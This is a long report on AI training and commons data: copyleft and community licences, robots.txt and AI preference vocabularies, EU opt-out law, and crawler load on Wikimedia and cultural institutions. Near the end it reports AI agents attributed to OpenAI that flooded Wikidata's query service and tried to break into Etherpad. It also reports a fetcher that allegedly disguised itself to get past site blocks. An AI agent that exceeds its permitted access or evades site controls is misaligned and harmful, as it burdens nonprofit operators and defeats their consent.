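Copyleft obliges people to share what they build from the licensed work. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Contextual Copyleft AI (CCAI) licence that extends this duty to models trained on the licensed code by treating them as derivative works. Developers would have to disclose the model's design and training data, according to DigiconAsia's *Digital ethics researchers propose copyleft licensing for AI models* (2026).

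Shanklin and colleagues expect the licence to give programmers more control, encourage open models and discourage "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open while withholding much of what people need to study it. They also accept that open models are easier to misuse, and think the licence can work only alongside regulation of how people use AI.

Copyleft licences have been extended before. The GNU Affero General Public License was created because companies were running modified copyleft programs as online services without distributing them, which meant they had no duty to share the source code. The Affero licence extended that duty to anyone offering a modified program as an online service. This worked because modifying a program already requires permission. It is harder for CCAI to do the same, because whether a model is a derivative work depends on copyright law, not on the licence's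 wording. *Generative AI and Creative Commons Licences* finds similar obstacles for share-alike conditions.

As of December 2025, no court had held that a model must be licensed under the GPL because its developer trained it on GPL code, according to Terms.Law's *Training on open source code* (2025). The main free-software organisations were wary of making this argument.

The theory is most persuasive for a model that mostly memorises. In *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, mjbommar, a contributor to an open-source forum, described training a five-million-parameter model to reproduce the 1994 version of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's code is under the GPL, but mjbommar released the weights under the permissive MIT licence to show how easily someone could use a model to get around a licence. A court might well treat those weights as a compressed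 copy of the kernel, but general coding models retain far less of any one program.

If the three volunteers put their noise-removal library under CCAI, and a court held that training needed permission, a company that trained on the library would have to release its training data to the public. It would drop the library rather than do that for a few thousand lines of code. *Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) already advises developers to be wary of strong copyleft, because they "may need to share more" than they want to or legally can. But according to *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023), the developers of two popular code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, used a training dataset that contains copyleft code.

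A company that ignored the licence would probably escape notice. The EU's training summaries cover large datasets, not single libraries, and a model rarely memorises code that appears only once or twice in its corpus. CCAI would have more leverage if a project as important as the Linux kernel adopted it. But the kernel's thousands of contributors own their code and would have to agree to the change.

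### What the open-source bodies require of training data

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves open-source software licences, and the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which publishes the GPL, both reject restrictions on use. They disagree about how much training data a developer must release.

Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a developer must release the model's parameters, the code for preparing data and training, and "data information". Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes that as enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The duty depends on the data:

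- **Open data**, which anyone may copy and share again: the developer must share it. Wikipedia's text belongs here.
- **Public data**, which anyone may inspect while it stays online: the developer must explain where to get it.
- **Obtainable data**, including data for sale: the developer must again explain where to get it.
- **Unshareable data**, such as medical records: the developer must describe its content and how they collected it.

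The OSI argues that training data does not play the same role for a model as source code does for a program, because people usually modify a model by training it further. It also thinks that requiring fully open data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude medicine. The OSI still requires the terms for a model's parameters to allow any use. BLOOM, a multilingual model, and StarCoder2, a coding model, both carry RAIL use restrictions. The OSI said they would probably qualify as open source AI if their developers changed the legal terms.

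The FSF's position is stricter. In slides for FOSDEM, a free-software conference, the FSF's Kooyman proposed draft criteria under which training data should be free and users should be able to retrain a model from scratch as well as adjust it. Which body is right depends on what a user wants to change. Someone who wants to improve a model's Welsh can continue training the weights, but someone who suspects that the model learned a falsehood from one archive needs the training data to rebuild it without that archive.

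In April 2026 the FSF called RAIL licences nonfree and unethical. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's complaint that they also don't require what users need to control their computing, including complete training inputs, settings and source code.

A month earlier, the FSF had applied its view to one of its own books. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* reports that the FSF found *Free as in Freedom*, a biography of its founder licensed under the GNU Free Documentation License, in Anthropic's training data. The FSF urged Anthropic to share its training inputs, model, settings and code with every user. Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic, not money* reports that the FSF wrote that if it joined a lawsuit such as *Bartz*, "we would certainly request user freedom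 as compensation". A court would be more likely to award damages than to grant that request.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (July 2026) found no settled consensus on how open-source principles apply to model weights. The OSI's definition helps commons institutions in one practical way, because a developer who wants the "open source AI" label must publish the open part of its corpus, which lets outsiders see how it used an institution's text. A company that does not want the label has no obligations under either body's criteria.

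### Licences for particular communities

Standard open licences give everyone the same terms, even though some users can do more with the material than others. A researcher in Nairobi and a multinational company can both download the same recordings of a Kenyan language, but the company has the computers and staff to sell a product first. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) accepts that openness alone does not make sharing fair and that the organisation should be clearer about where its licences do not work.

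The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), which the legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino drafted with colleagues, sets different terms for users depending on their country's income. According to *NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026), all users must give credit and share adaptations under the same licence. The only further duty falls on users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, who must first provide a benefit that the dataset's provider specifies, such as money, access to computers, training or a role in developing the system. The licence has no general ban on commercial use.

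The first dataset under NOODL was DhoNam, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a language about five million people in Kenya speak. The people who built it chose the licence in workshops. An American company that wants to use DhoNam has to contact them and agree on a benefit, but a Chinese company does not, because China is not a high-income country. Tarkowski regards this as a flaw, since some of the largest AI companies are Chinese. The Esethu licence, from the African research laboratory Lelapa, instead separates uses in Africa from uses everywhere else.

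A breach involving DhoNam would be somewhat easier to notice than one involving the noise-removal library, because few collections of Dholuo speech exist. A new product that understands Dholuo would raise suspicion, though it would not prove a breach. Tarkowski sees no clear answer to what a community could do about a breach, and thinks a trusted institution would have to manage access on its behalf. A careful company building a general model would probably skip DhoNam, because Dholuo is a tiny part of its market and the price would have to be negotiated, but a company that wanted to sell a Dholuo product would have a reason to negotiate.

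NOODL has hardly spread so far. A second example of its use is Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), a collection of just over 350 English-language radio clips from northern Uganda. Its description limits the clips to language research and noncommercial use, but NOODL itself has no such limit, so a start-up in Kampala would have to ask which terms apply.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, keeps closer control of its language tools through its own Kaitiakitanga licences, named after the Māori principle of guardianship. The licence for its programming interface forbids surveillance, tracking and building Māori corpora (Kukutai 2024). Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* similarly forbids using its tool Kaituhi to build Māori datasets or language models. For Rongo, a pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media names itself guardian of the speech users share and promises to use it only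 in ways that fit Māori values and help revive the language.

Developers cannot simply download Te Hiku's recordings. They have to accept the licence terms to use its interface, and Te Hiku can watch for customers who send suspiciously many requests. This gives Te Hiku far more practical power than NOODL gives the Dholuo speakers, but Te Hiku also has to run servers and decide who gets access, which an open licence would not require.

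Museums and archives often hold Indigenous material that the community it comes from does not legally own. The nonprofit Local Contexts offers Traditional Knowledge and Biocultural Labels, which communities use to state how outsiders should treat such material, for example by giving credit or not selling it. The labels are notices and do not grant or withhold legal rights. In September 2026, Creative Commons and Local Contexts published joint advice on using the labels alongside Creative Commons licences. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (Harris, 2026) explains that some heritage may not suit open access, and that institutions should involve communities before deciding so that the communities can give or refuse informed consent.

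Suppose a museum publishes recordings of songs under CC BY, with a noncommercial label from the community. The licence permits the commercial use that the community has asked people to avoid, and a dataset builder's program will probably read the licence and miss the label. This breaks no legal duty, though a considerate developer who reads the label may leave the songs out. If the community objects strongly to AI training, the museum would do better to keep the recordings offline, as the guidance allows.

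### How incompatible licences split a corpus

Each of these licences may suit its own community, but their different terms can make the data hard to combine. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026), an audit of more than twenty families of African-language corpora, shows that this problem exists even with older licences. Text under CC BY-SA and text under CC BY-NC cannot go into a single adapted work, because the first licence requires the result to be open to commercial use and the second forbids that. A builder may still place the two sets of files side by side, each under its own licence, but cannot publish a merged version in which, say, sentences from one translate sentences from the other.

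The audit also found unreliable licence labels. WAXAL, a speech collection, is labelled CC BY 4.0, but its own dataset card contradicts this. Tanzil, a collection of Quran text, is labelled CC BY but has a NoDerivatives clause, so nobody may publish an annotated version. JW300, a collection of translated religious texts, disappeared from a major repository after a legal audit found that it violated the source's terms of use.

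New share-alike licences make it harder to combine material, because each one requires adaptations to carry that same licence. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) makes this point about existing share-alike licences, and it applies equally to NOODL and Wikipedia's CC BY-SA. Use restrictions cause a similar conflict. The GPL forbids adding them, so nobody can merge RAIL code into a GPL program. Licences also differ on who gets easier terms. A researcher in India gets them under NOODL but not under Esethu, so merging Dholuo and isiXhosa speech would involve two sets of duties. Karaitiana Taiuru, who writes about Māori data sovereignty, has proposed five more licences based on Kaitiakitanga.

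These conflicts most affect people who publish what they combine. A company that trains in private and relies on fair use can mix all of these collections, but a university group assembling an open speech corpus has to comply with every licence at once or drop the collections that conflict. In languages with only a handful of collections, dropping one can remove much of the material, and the group that loses it is often the local one the licence was meant to help.

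## Opt-outs and machine-readable preferences

Instead of changing its licences, a commons institution can publish a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of how it wants AI developers to use its pages. An opt-out is a preference signal that refuses a use. Publishing one costs almost nothing, and in the EU it can have legal force that a new licence clause mostly lacks. But it works only on developers who look for it, and it usually covers a web address rather than the text itself.

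### What robots.txt does

Most opt-outs sit in robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website. The convention dates from the 1990s, when site owners wanted to keep search engines from overloading their servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, formally standardised it in 2022. A compliant crawler fetches this file first and looks for the rules addressed to its own name. The sample below refuses training and allows search:

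```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Allow: /
```

- The first four lines name the crawlers that the next rule applies to. GPTBot collects training data for OpenAI, ClaudeBot does so for Anthropic, and CCBot belongs to Common Crawl. Google-Extended is only a label. Googlebot fetches the page in any case, and Google checks the label before using the page for some of its generative models.
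- `Disallow: /` bars those crawlers from every page, because every path on a site begins with a slash.
- `User-agent: *` starts the rules for every crawler that the file does not name, including Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot.
- `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y` uses a format that the IETF is still drafting. It tells a crawler that it may fetch the pages for a search engine but not for training. Software that does not know the format skips the line.
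- `Allow: /` lets these crawlers fetch everything.

A crawler follows the group that names it and ignores the general one, so the `Content-Usage` line doesn't apply to GPTBot. The owner therefore has to know the crawlers' names and what each is for. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) lists three for OpenAI alone: GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for fetching a page when a user asks for it.

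Site owners often don't write their own robots.txt files. Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for millions of websites, offers to do it for its customers. By the autumn of 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used this service to refuse training, according to Technology Decisions' *Cloudflare gives creators new tool to control use of their content*. In August 2026 Cloudflare began generating the file from each customer's dashboard settings, on free and paid plans alike, and made refusing training the default for sites that carry advertising, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, notes that there are only three settings and that they can't express a different policy for each crawler. A refusal in such a file may therefore be Cloudflare's default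 and not a considered choice by the people who run the site.

*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), one of the IETF's two drafts, specifies that a crawler applies the version of robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page, so later changes do not affect copies already taken. A change takes effect only after the crawler has read the new file and fetched the page again. The crawler may store robots.txt for up to 24 hours.

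Wikipedia's photosynthesis article could reach a training corpus by five routes. If the Wikimedia Foundation opted out of AI training, the opt-out would cover only two of them, Common Crawl and the developer's own crawler, and only for future visits. A developer can download Wikipedia's official dump without crawling the site. A customer of the paid feed has a contract, which would normally override a general preference. Mirror sites have their own robots.txt files, so Wikipedia's would not apply to them.

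### The newer vocabularies

The traditional rules in robots.txt control who may fetch a page but not what they do with it afterwards. Several groups have tried to add rules for that later use.

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in January 2025 and gave it until August to produce a standard. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, as the group's history in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* records. By March 2026 the members had taken many of the contentious terms out of the vocabulary so that they could agree on the rest, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, the September draft, define three categories:

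- `train-ai` covers using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- `ai-use` covers feeding a page to a generative model when the user did not supply it, which includes most retrieval.
- `search` covers applications that mainly direct people to pages. They must link to the original and may show excerpts, but not generated summaries.

The August draft had only two of these. The September draft added `ai-use` but still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect a consensus of the group.

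Training a model only to classify or rank text falls outside `train-ai`, so a developer could respect a refusal and still use the page to build a quality filter like Ai2's. Permission for search includes training models that serve only the search engine. If a developer receives conflicting statements about a page, the most restrictive applies by default. If it receives none, the preference is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what the developer should do. They also say that a developer who receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it.

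In September 2025, Cloudflare published its Content Signals Policy, which adds a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no` to robots.txt. The accompanying text presents the signals as conditions of access and a reservation of rights under EU law. Google had not committed to honouring them at launch, according to Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare offers way to block AI Overviews*. A year later, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft for crawlers that serve both search and AI. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, reports that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs, while Bing's support for stating them in robots.txt was still pending.

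| | Refuse training | Refuse retrieval | Allow search | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF drafts | `train-ai=n` | `ai-use=n` | `search=y` | Draft without consensus, September 2026 |
| Content Signals | `ai-train=no` | `ai-input=no` | `search=yes` | In use since 2025 |
| TDMRep | `tdm-reservation: 1` | The same flag covers all text and data mining | No separate setting | Published by a W3C community group, but not a W3C standard |

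Cloudflare's `ai-train` label and the IETF draft's `train-ai` label are easy to confuse. An owner who mixes them up and writes `train-ai=no` expresses no preference under the IETF draft, which recognises only `y` and `n`. The labels also differ in scope, since `ai-train` covers training AI models in general and `train-ai` covers training only generative ones.

The European Commission is trying to decide which opt-out methods developers must recognise. It consulted until 9 January 2026 and plans to publish a list of generally agreed methods and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, describes an evaluation of seven protocols and strong disagreement over them. Stakeholders disagreed again at a workshop in June, and the Commission postponed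 the next one.

*Copyright & AI*, from the Disruptive Competition Project, a policy blog that represents the technology industry's view, argues that none of the seven is fit for purpose. In its view, TDMRep (the TDM Reservation Protocol), which French publishers developed, adds nothing to robots.txt and may contradict it when a site sets the flag but lets GPTBot in. The blog also criticises attaching the refusal to each file as metadata, because websites routinely strip metadata when they compress images. These are fair technical points, but the blog's preferred answer, improving robots.txt through the IETF, relies on a group that has missed its deadlines. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission dated 19 October, still found "No agreed standard".

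### Where an opt-out has legal force

An opt-out matters most in the EU, where it takes a work out of the general text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the copyright directive, so a company needs permission to mine it. For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve rights. The AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations.

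According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), companies that signed the voluntary Code of Practice have promised to use crawlers that respect robots.txt and any later IETF version that proves feasible. They have also promised to respect other suitable machine-readable methods, so the contents of the Commission's list matter. The AI Office supervises every provider, whether or not it signed.

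Courts have been strict about the form of opt-outs. In the LAION case, the photo agency's website stated its ban on automated copying in ordinary prose. In 2024, Hamburg's lower court thought this might count as machine-readable, since software can now interpret prose. The appeal court was not persuaded that software could have acted on it in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court rejected Dutch news publishers' opt-out against a media monitoring company because their robots.txt files named only certain AI crawlers, not that company's.

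Commons institutions face a further difficulty. The directive lets rightsholders reserve their rights, but Wikipedia's volunteers own the text while the Wikimedia Foundation controls robots.txt, so a developer could argue that the Foundation's file reserves nothing. Keller and Thomson point out that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server.

An EU opt-out removes only the Article 4 exception and leaves the licence in place. A developer who can't rely on the exception can still copy CC BY or CC BY-SA text for any purpose under the licence, provided it gives credit if it shares the text. An opt-out could therefore do no more for Wikipedia than make the licence's conditions apply. It would do much more for an article under CC BY-NC, because a company would then have no permission to copy it.

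American law has no equivalent. If training is fair use, the developer does not need permission, so refusing permission changes little. Publishers have also tried to enforce robots.txt through the law against circumventing technical protection measures. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A site's terms of service may support a contract claim, but usually only if the visitor has agreed to them.

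The EU's rules may change, as the Commission is reviewing the directive. *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission took comments on copyright and AI until 3 November. According to Stanciuc's *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (2026), it has also asked publishers whether Google's separate opt-out for AI answers in its search engine is adequate.

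### Opt-outs for code and at Common Crawl

Programmers rarely control the server their code sits on, so robots.txt is of little use to them. BigCode, a research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, lets them opt out of The Stack, the dataset of openly licensed source code it first released in 2022. A programmer enters a GitHub username into a tool called Am I in The Stack, sees which repositories the dataset contains, and can ask the project to remove them. The maintainers leave those repositories out of the next version. Anyone who downloads The Stack must also agree to replace old copies with the latest usable version.

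Unlike robots.txt, that last condition covers copies already taken. But it depends on downloaders keeping their word, and it does nothing about models that have already trained on the code. Code is also included by default, so the work of programmers who have never heard of The Stack stays in it. Code that someone else has copied into their own repository may stay too, because the opt-out request is tied to an account.

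Software Heritage, whose archive supplied the second version of The Stack, made a similar request in 2023. It asked anyone training on its collection to identify the code they used, release the resulting models openly, and, where possible, let authors exclude their code before training begins. Code is probably the easiest material for this. A contributor to *Creative Commons launches CC Signals*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, points out that well-kept software carries copyright notices, a licence and a record of each person's changes. A typical image online has none of these.

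Publishers can opt out of Common Crawl through ordinary robots.txt, but this only keeps their pages out of new archives. Removing pages already archived is much harder. In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that publishers had asked Common Crawl to delete their articles and were told the work was under way, but the articles were still in the archives. Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, told him that the file format was meant to be immutable. Developers can filter old archives against current opt-outs, as the builders of the Swiss model Apertus did, but few others are known to do so.

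### How many sites refuse

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) first showed how quickly refusals were spreading. Their audit covered the websites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open training corpora built from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that contributed the most tokens to each corpus (3,950 after overlaps) and another 10,000 at random from the 10.1 million sites that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to collect monthly copies of each site's robots.txt and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

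Sites that fully refused at least one AI organisation's crawler accounted for about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could block. News sites changed the most, with the restricted share of their tokens rising from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service were even more restrictive, and about 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling or AI use.

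Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it shut out at least one of seven organisations, so their totals overstate what any single developer would lose. Among C4's largest sites, 25.9% of tokens were closed to OpenAI, 13.3% to Anthropic and to Common Crawl, and 4.1% to Meta. Site owners refused well-known developers more often than obscure ones, probably because those were the names they had heard of. Some owners got the names wrong, as on the 4.5% of sites that refused "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", which Anthropic does not recognise, but not ClaudeBot. The pages were already in the corpora (C4 dates from 2019), so the audit measured what a developer who obeyed every refusal would lose by collecting the same sites again.

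Later counts show that refusal rates depend heavily on the kind of site. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023, compared with 9% of sites known for misinformation.

Mehri and colleagues found that few of the start-ups they sampled block AI crawlers. They drew a random sample of 600 business software and finance start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, and could read the settings of 569 on 7 October 2026. Of these, 18 blocked an AI training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 did not mention AI crawlers. Twenty-six had a Content Signals line. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data and do not extend their results to the wider web. Start-ups want readers and have little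 text worth protecting, whereas newspapers sell their text. Commons institutions fall in between because they want readers but don't sell their text.

### Which crawlers obey

A refusal only matters if crawlers respect it. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested this on websites at their own university, Duke. Over 40 days they published increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, which asked crawlers first to slow down, then to keep to one part of a site, and finally to stay away. They tracked 130 crawlers that identified themselves and found that fewer complied as the rules became stricter. AI search crawlers rarely fetched the file.

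An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, *Somesite I Used to Crawl*, found a similar divide. Most of the large companies' training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, while most of the assistants that fetch pages for users did not. Perplexity, an AI search company, tells site owners that its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores the file because a person asked for the page. That argument is reasonable when someone wants to read a single page, but much weaker when an agent opens hundreds of pages to answer one question.

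These tests can only track crawlers that identify themselves. In August 2025 Cloudflare tested for undeclared crawling by setting up new websites that no search engine had indexed, refusing all crawlers in robots.txt, and then asking Perplexity about the sites. Perplexity's service answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity disputed that the disguised traffic was its own. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in the result, but the test's design was sound and easy to repeat.

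The evidence suggests that robots.txt keeps pages out of the large American developers' own training crawls fairly well but is poor at stopping retrieval. That is close to the opposite of what the Wikimedia Foundation wants, since it objects mainly to uncredited retrieval. Institutions that want to refuse retrieval requests need to block them technically.

### Copies at other addresses

A robots.txt file applies only to the website that hosts it, so its opt-out does not cover copies of a page on other websites, as Fan and colleagues found with *The New York Times*.

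One remedy is to put the preference inside the file, so that it travels with every copy. Some image and document formats allow this. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* lists two general labelling schemes, C2PA and IPTC PLUS, among current opt-out methods. But an encyclopedia is mostly text, and Illyes and Thomson note that plain text has no standard place for such a label.

The other remedy is a registry, a database of owners' opt-outs that developers check before training. The European Commission has studied one based on fingerprints, short codes that software computes from the content. Pinsent Masons reports that the study found fingerprinting could identify works even after people share, reformat or rename them.

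A registry would suit a photographer with finished pictures but would suit Wikipedia badly. Editors change the articles constantly, so the fingerprints would need frequent updating or a loose match. A loose match would also catch quotations and translations by people who were entitled to make them and who may welcome AI use. And someone would have to register each article on behalf of several hundred authors. The idea is more practical for Software Heritage because it already gives every archived file a permanent identifier computed from its contents.

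### Refusals that also shut out research and preservation

Many site owners who want to refuse commercial AI also refuse other users, because robots.txt gives them few ways to separate the two. Longpre and colleagues found that some owners, faced with a growing list of crawler names, blocked every crawler. Others blocked Common Crawl or the Internet Archive to keep AI companies from downloading the archived copies. Of the tokens from C4's largest sites, 3.2% were closed to the Internet Archive.

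When sites block Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, researchers and Wikipedia editors lose material they use. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, and Wikipedia editors link to the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine when a page they have cited disappears. The audit in *Consent in Crisis* also depended on the Wayback Machine, and Longpre and colleagues had to exclude sites they could not retrieve from it. The audit will be harder to repeat as more sites refuse the Internet Archive.

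European law treats research and commercial users differently, because the research exception in Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive applies even if the owner has opted out. But a university library's crawler receives the same `Disallow` line as a company's, and if it complies, it skips pages it could lawfully copy.

Creative Commons wants the rules to allow such uses. In its October submission, it supports an opt-out standard and an EU registry, provided that public-interest uses are protected. It also asks the Commission to broaden Article 3 and let researchers publish the datasets they mine, so that others can check their results. The first version of its CC Signals, in 2025, tried to write an exemption into robots.txt with the line `Content-Usage: ai=n;exceptions=cc-op`. The IETF's current draft allows additions like this after the semicolon but requires software to ignore any it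 does not recognize. A crawler that does not support the exemption would therefore treat the line as a plain refusal, and the exemption would not help the researchers it was meant for.

Artists and publishers object that exemptions become loopholes, and the nonprofit LAION is a good example. A German court accepted that the research exception covered LAION's copying. Stability AI, a company, helped fund LAION's largest dataset and trained its image generator Stable Diffusion on it. In 2022 the writer Andy Baio used the term "data laundering" for this arrangement, in which academics and nonprofits collect material under lenient rules and companies then use the result. Letting researchers publish their datasets, as Creative Commons proposes, would make this easier unless the owners' refusals stayed attached to the data.

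The objection is strongest against exemptions based on who collects the data. An exemption based on use is harder to abuse. The Internet Archive could keep a page for readers, while the page's opt-out would still bind any company that took the page from the archive for training. Article 4 arguably requires this already, but a company has to be able to see the opt-out, and archives generally do not pass it on in a form that a developer's software would check. Preservation and research that releases no model would be safe to exempt on these terms. The hard case is a nonprofit that trains a model and publishes the weights, because any company can then use the model commercially without accessing the pages.

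## Blocking and slowing crawlers

A server can refuse requests from crawlers that ignore robots.txt, delay them, or set a condition for answering them. Commons institutions that do this are mostly trying to keep their sites running. Many don't mind AI developers having the text, which their licences already allow people to copy, but they pay for every copy a crawler downloads.

### What crawlers cost

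Because many people want the same few pages, Wikimedia keeps copies of recently requested pages in caching centres around the world, so most readers get an article from a nearby machine that does little work. A request for a page nobody has opened lately has to travel to a main data centre, which costs much more. Crawlers are more likely to make these requests because they read everything, while people mostly read about popular subjects. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, by three Wikimedia staff (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025), reports that bots account for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. It also reports that the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs copying Wikimedia Commons.

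The steady load from crawlers leaves less capacity for surges. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, so many readers played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan that some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

HaeB, a Wikipedia volunteer, replied that Wikimedia had caused part of the problem because it had offered no bulk download of Commons media files for more than a decade, so anyone who wanted them had to fetch them one by one. Mueller answered that crawlers also scrape text that Wikimedia does offer in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every website. That is a good answer for text, but it doesn't refute HaeB's point about images, and image downloads caused the growth in bandwidth.

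Smaller institutions have less capacity to spare. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (Weinberg, 2025), written for the GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University, surveyed 43 museums, libraries, archives and companies that host their collections. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those blamed bots gathering AI training data. Seven more thought bots might be responsible. These are the respondents' guesses, and Weinberg warns that those with traffic problems were more likely to reply.

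Individual accounts of bot traffic are more persuasive than the totals. One collection that has about 500 visits on a normal day gets around 10,000 on one day each month. The library of the University of North Carolina had about 15 catalogue searches containing the words "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, and 11,329 on 4 December, from thousands of addresses. A catalogue generates a page for every search, so a program that follows every link may never finish. Many institutions learned about the bots only when their sites crashed, because common analytics software doesn't count bots. One hosting company raised its fees by 10% to cover the extra traffic.

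University repositories, which hold papers and theses, report much the same. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) describes a survey by the Confederation of Open Access Repositories (COAR) that received 66 responses. Over 90% of these repositories had problems with aggressive bots, often several times a week, according to Amell's (2025) summary of the results.

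Open-source projects are exposed to crawlers because a code repository has a separate page for every version of every file. Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote in March 2025 that in some weeks he spent between a fifth and all of his working time fending off crawlers. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) says that some companies have tried lawsuits, but that these are not a practical option for open-source projects.

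### The Wikidata outage of May 2026

Wikidata's query service lets anyone run complex queries on its database. Its engineers kept a public log of what happened when scrapers overloaded it on 7 May 2026 (Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026)). Queries began to time out. The database's own limiter could not distinguish scrapers from the internal program that copies new edits into the service, so it slowed both. The service's data fell behind, which triggered a safeguard that also slowed requests to Wikidata's main site.

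On Friday 8 May the engineers limited the worst offenders, but the outage lasted through the weekend. They had identified these from a sample of one in 128 requests across all Wikimedia sites, which missed one scraper, presumably because its queries were infrequent but used a lot of computing power. On Monday they found the scraper in the service's full logs and limited it, and timeouts returned to normal. During the outage, half of outside queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill, and Wikipedia's Donors Are Paying* (2026).

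The engineers' log does not name the scrapers' owners. On 5 October, the Foundation named agents it attributes to OpenAI as a possible cause and reported that they had sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The agents had also tried and failed to break into Etherpad, a public note-taking tool. The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

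OpenAI replied that it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). In the part of the reply that Reuters reported, OpenAI neither accepted nor denied a role in the outage. The link to its agents is therefore a suspicion, though it comes from the people best placed to judge, and other scrapers may have done most of the damage.

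The Foundation also asked AI companies to make their systems easy for nonprofit site owners to identify. Most defences depend on the site owner knowing who is sending the requests.

### Rate limits and address blocks

A rate limit caps how much one client may request in a given time. In the usual design, each client has an allowance that shrinks with every request and refills steadily. When the allowance runs out, the server returns errors until some of it has refilled. At a limit of 200 pages a minute, a crawler using one internet address would need about three and a half days to copy a million pages, which is tolerable for both sides. A crawler using 10,000 addresses could copy the same pages in half a minute without any address exceeding the limit.

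Many crawlers spread their requests across a large number of addresses. Weinberg's respondents described swarms from hundreds of thousands, or even millions. A small research lab at the Pratt Institute in New York, which runs its own database on Wikidata's software, received nearly a million requests a day from disguised bots. If those came from 100,000 addresses, each would have sent only about ten a day. A daily limit low enough to block them would also block a reader who opened ten pages.

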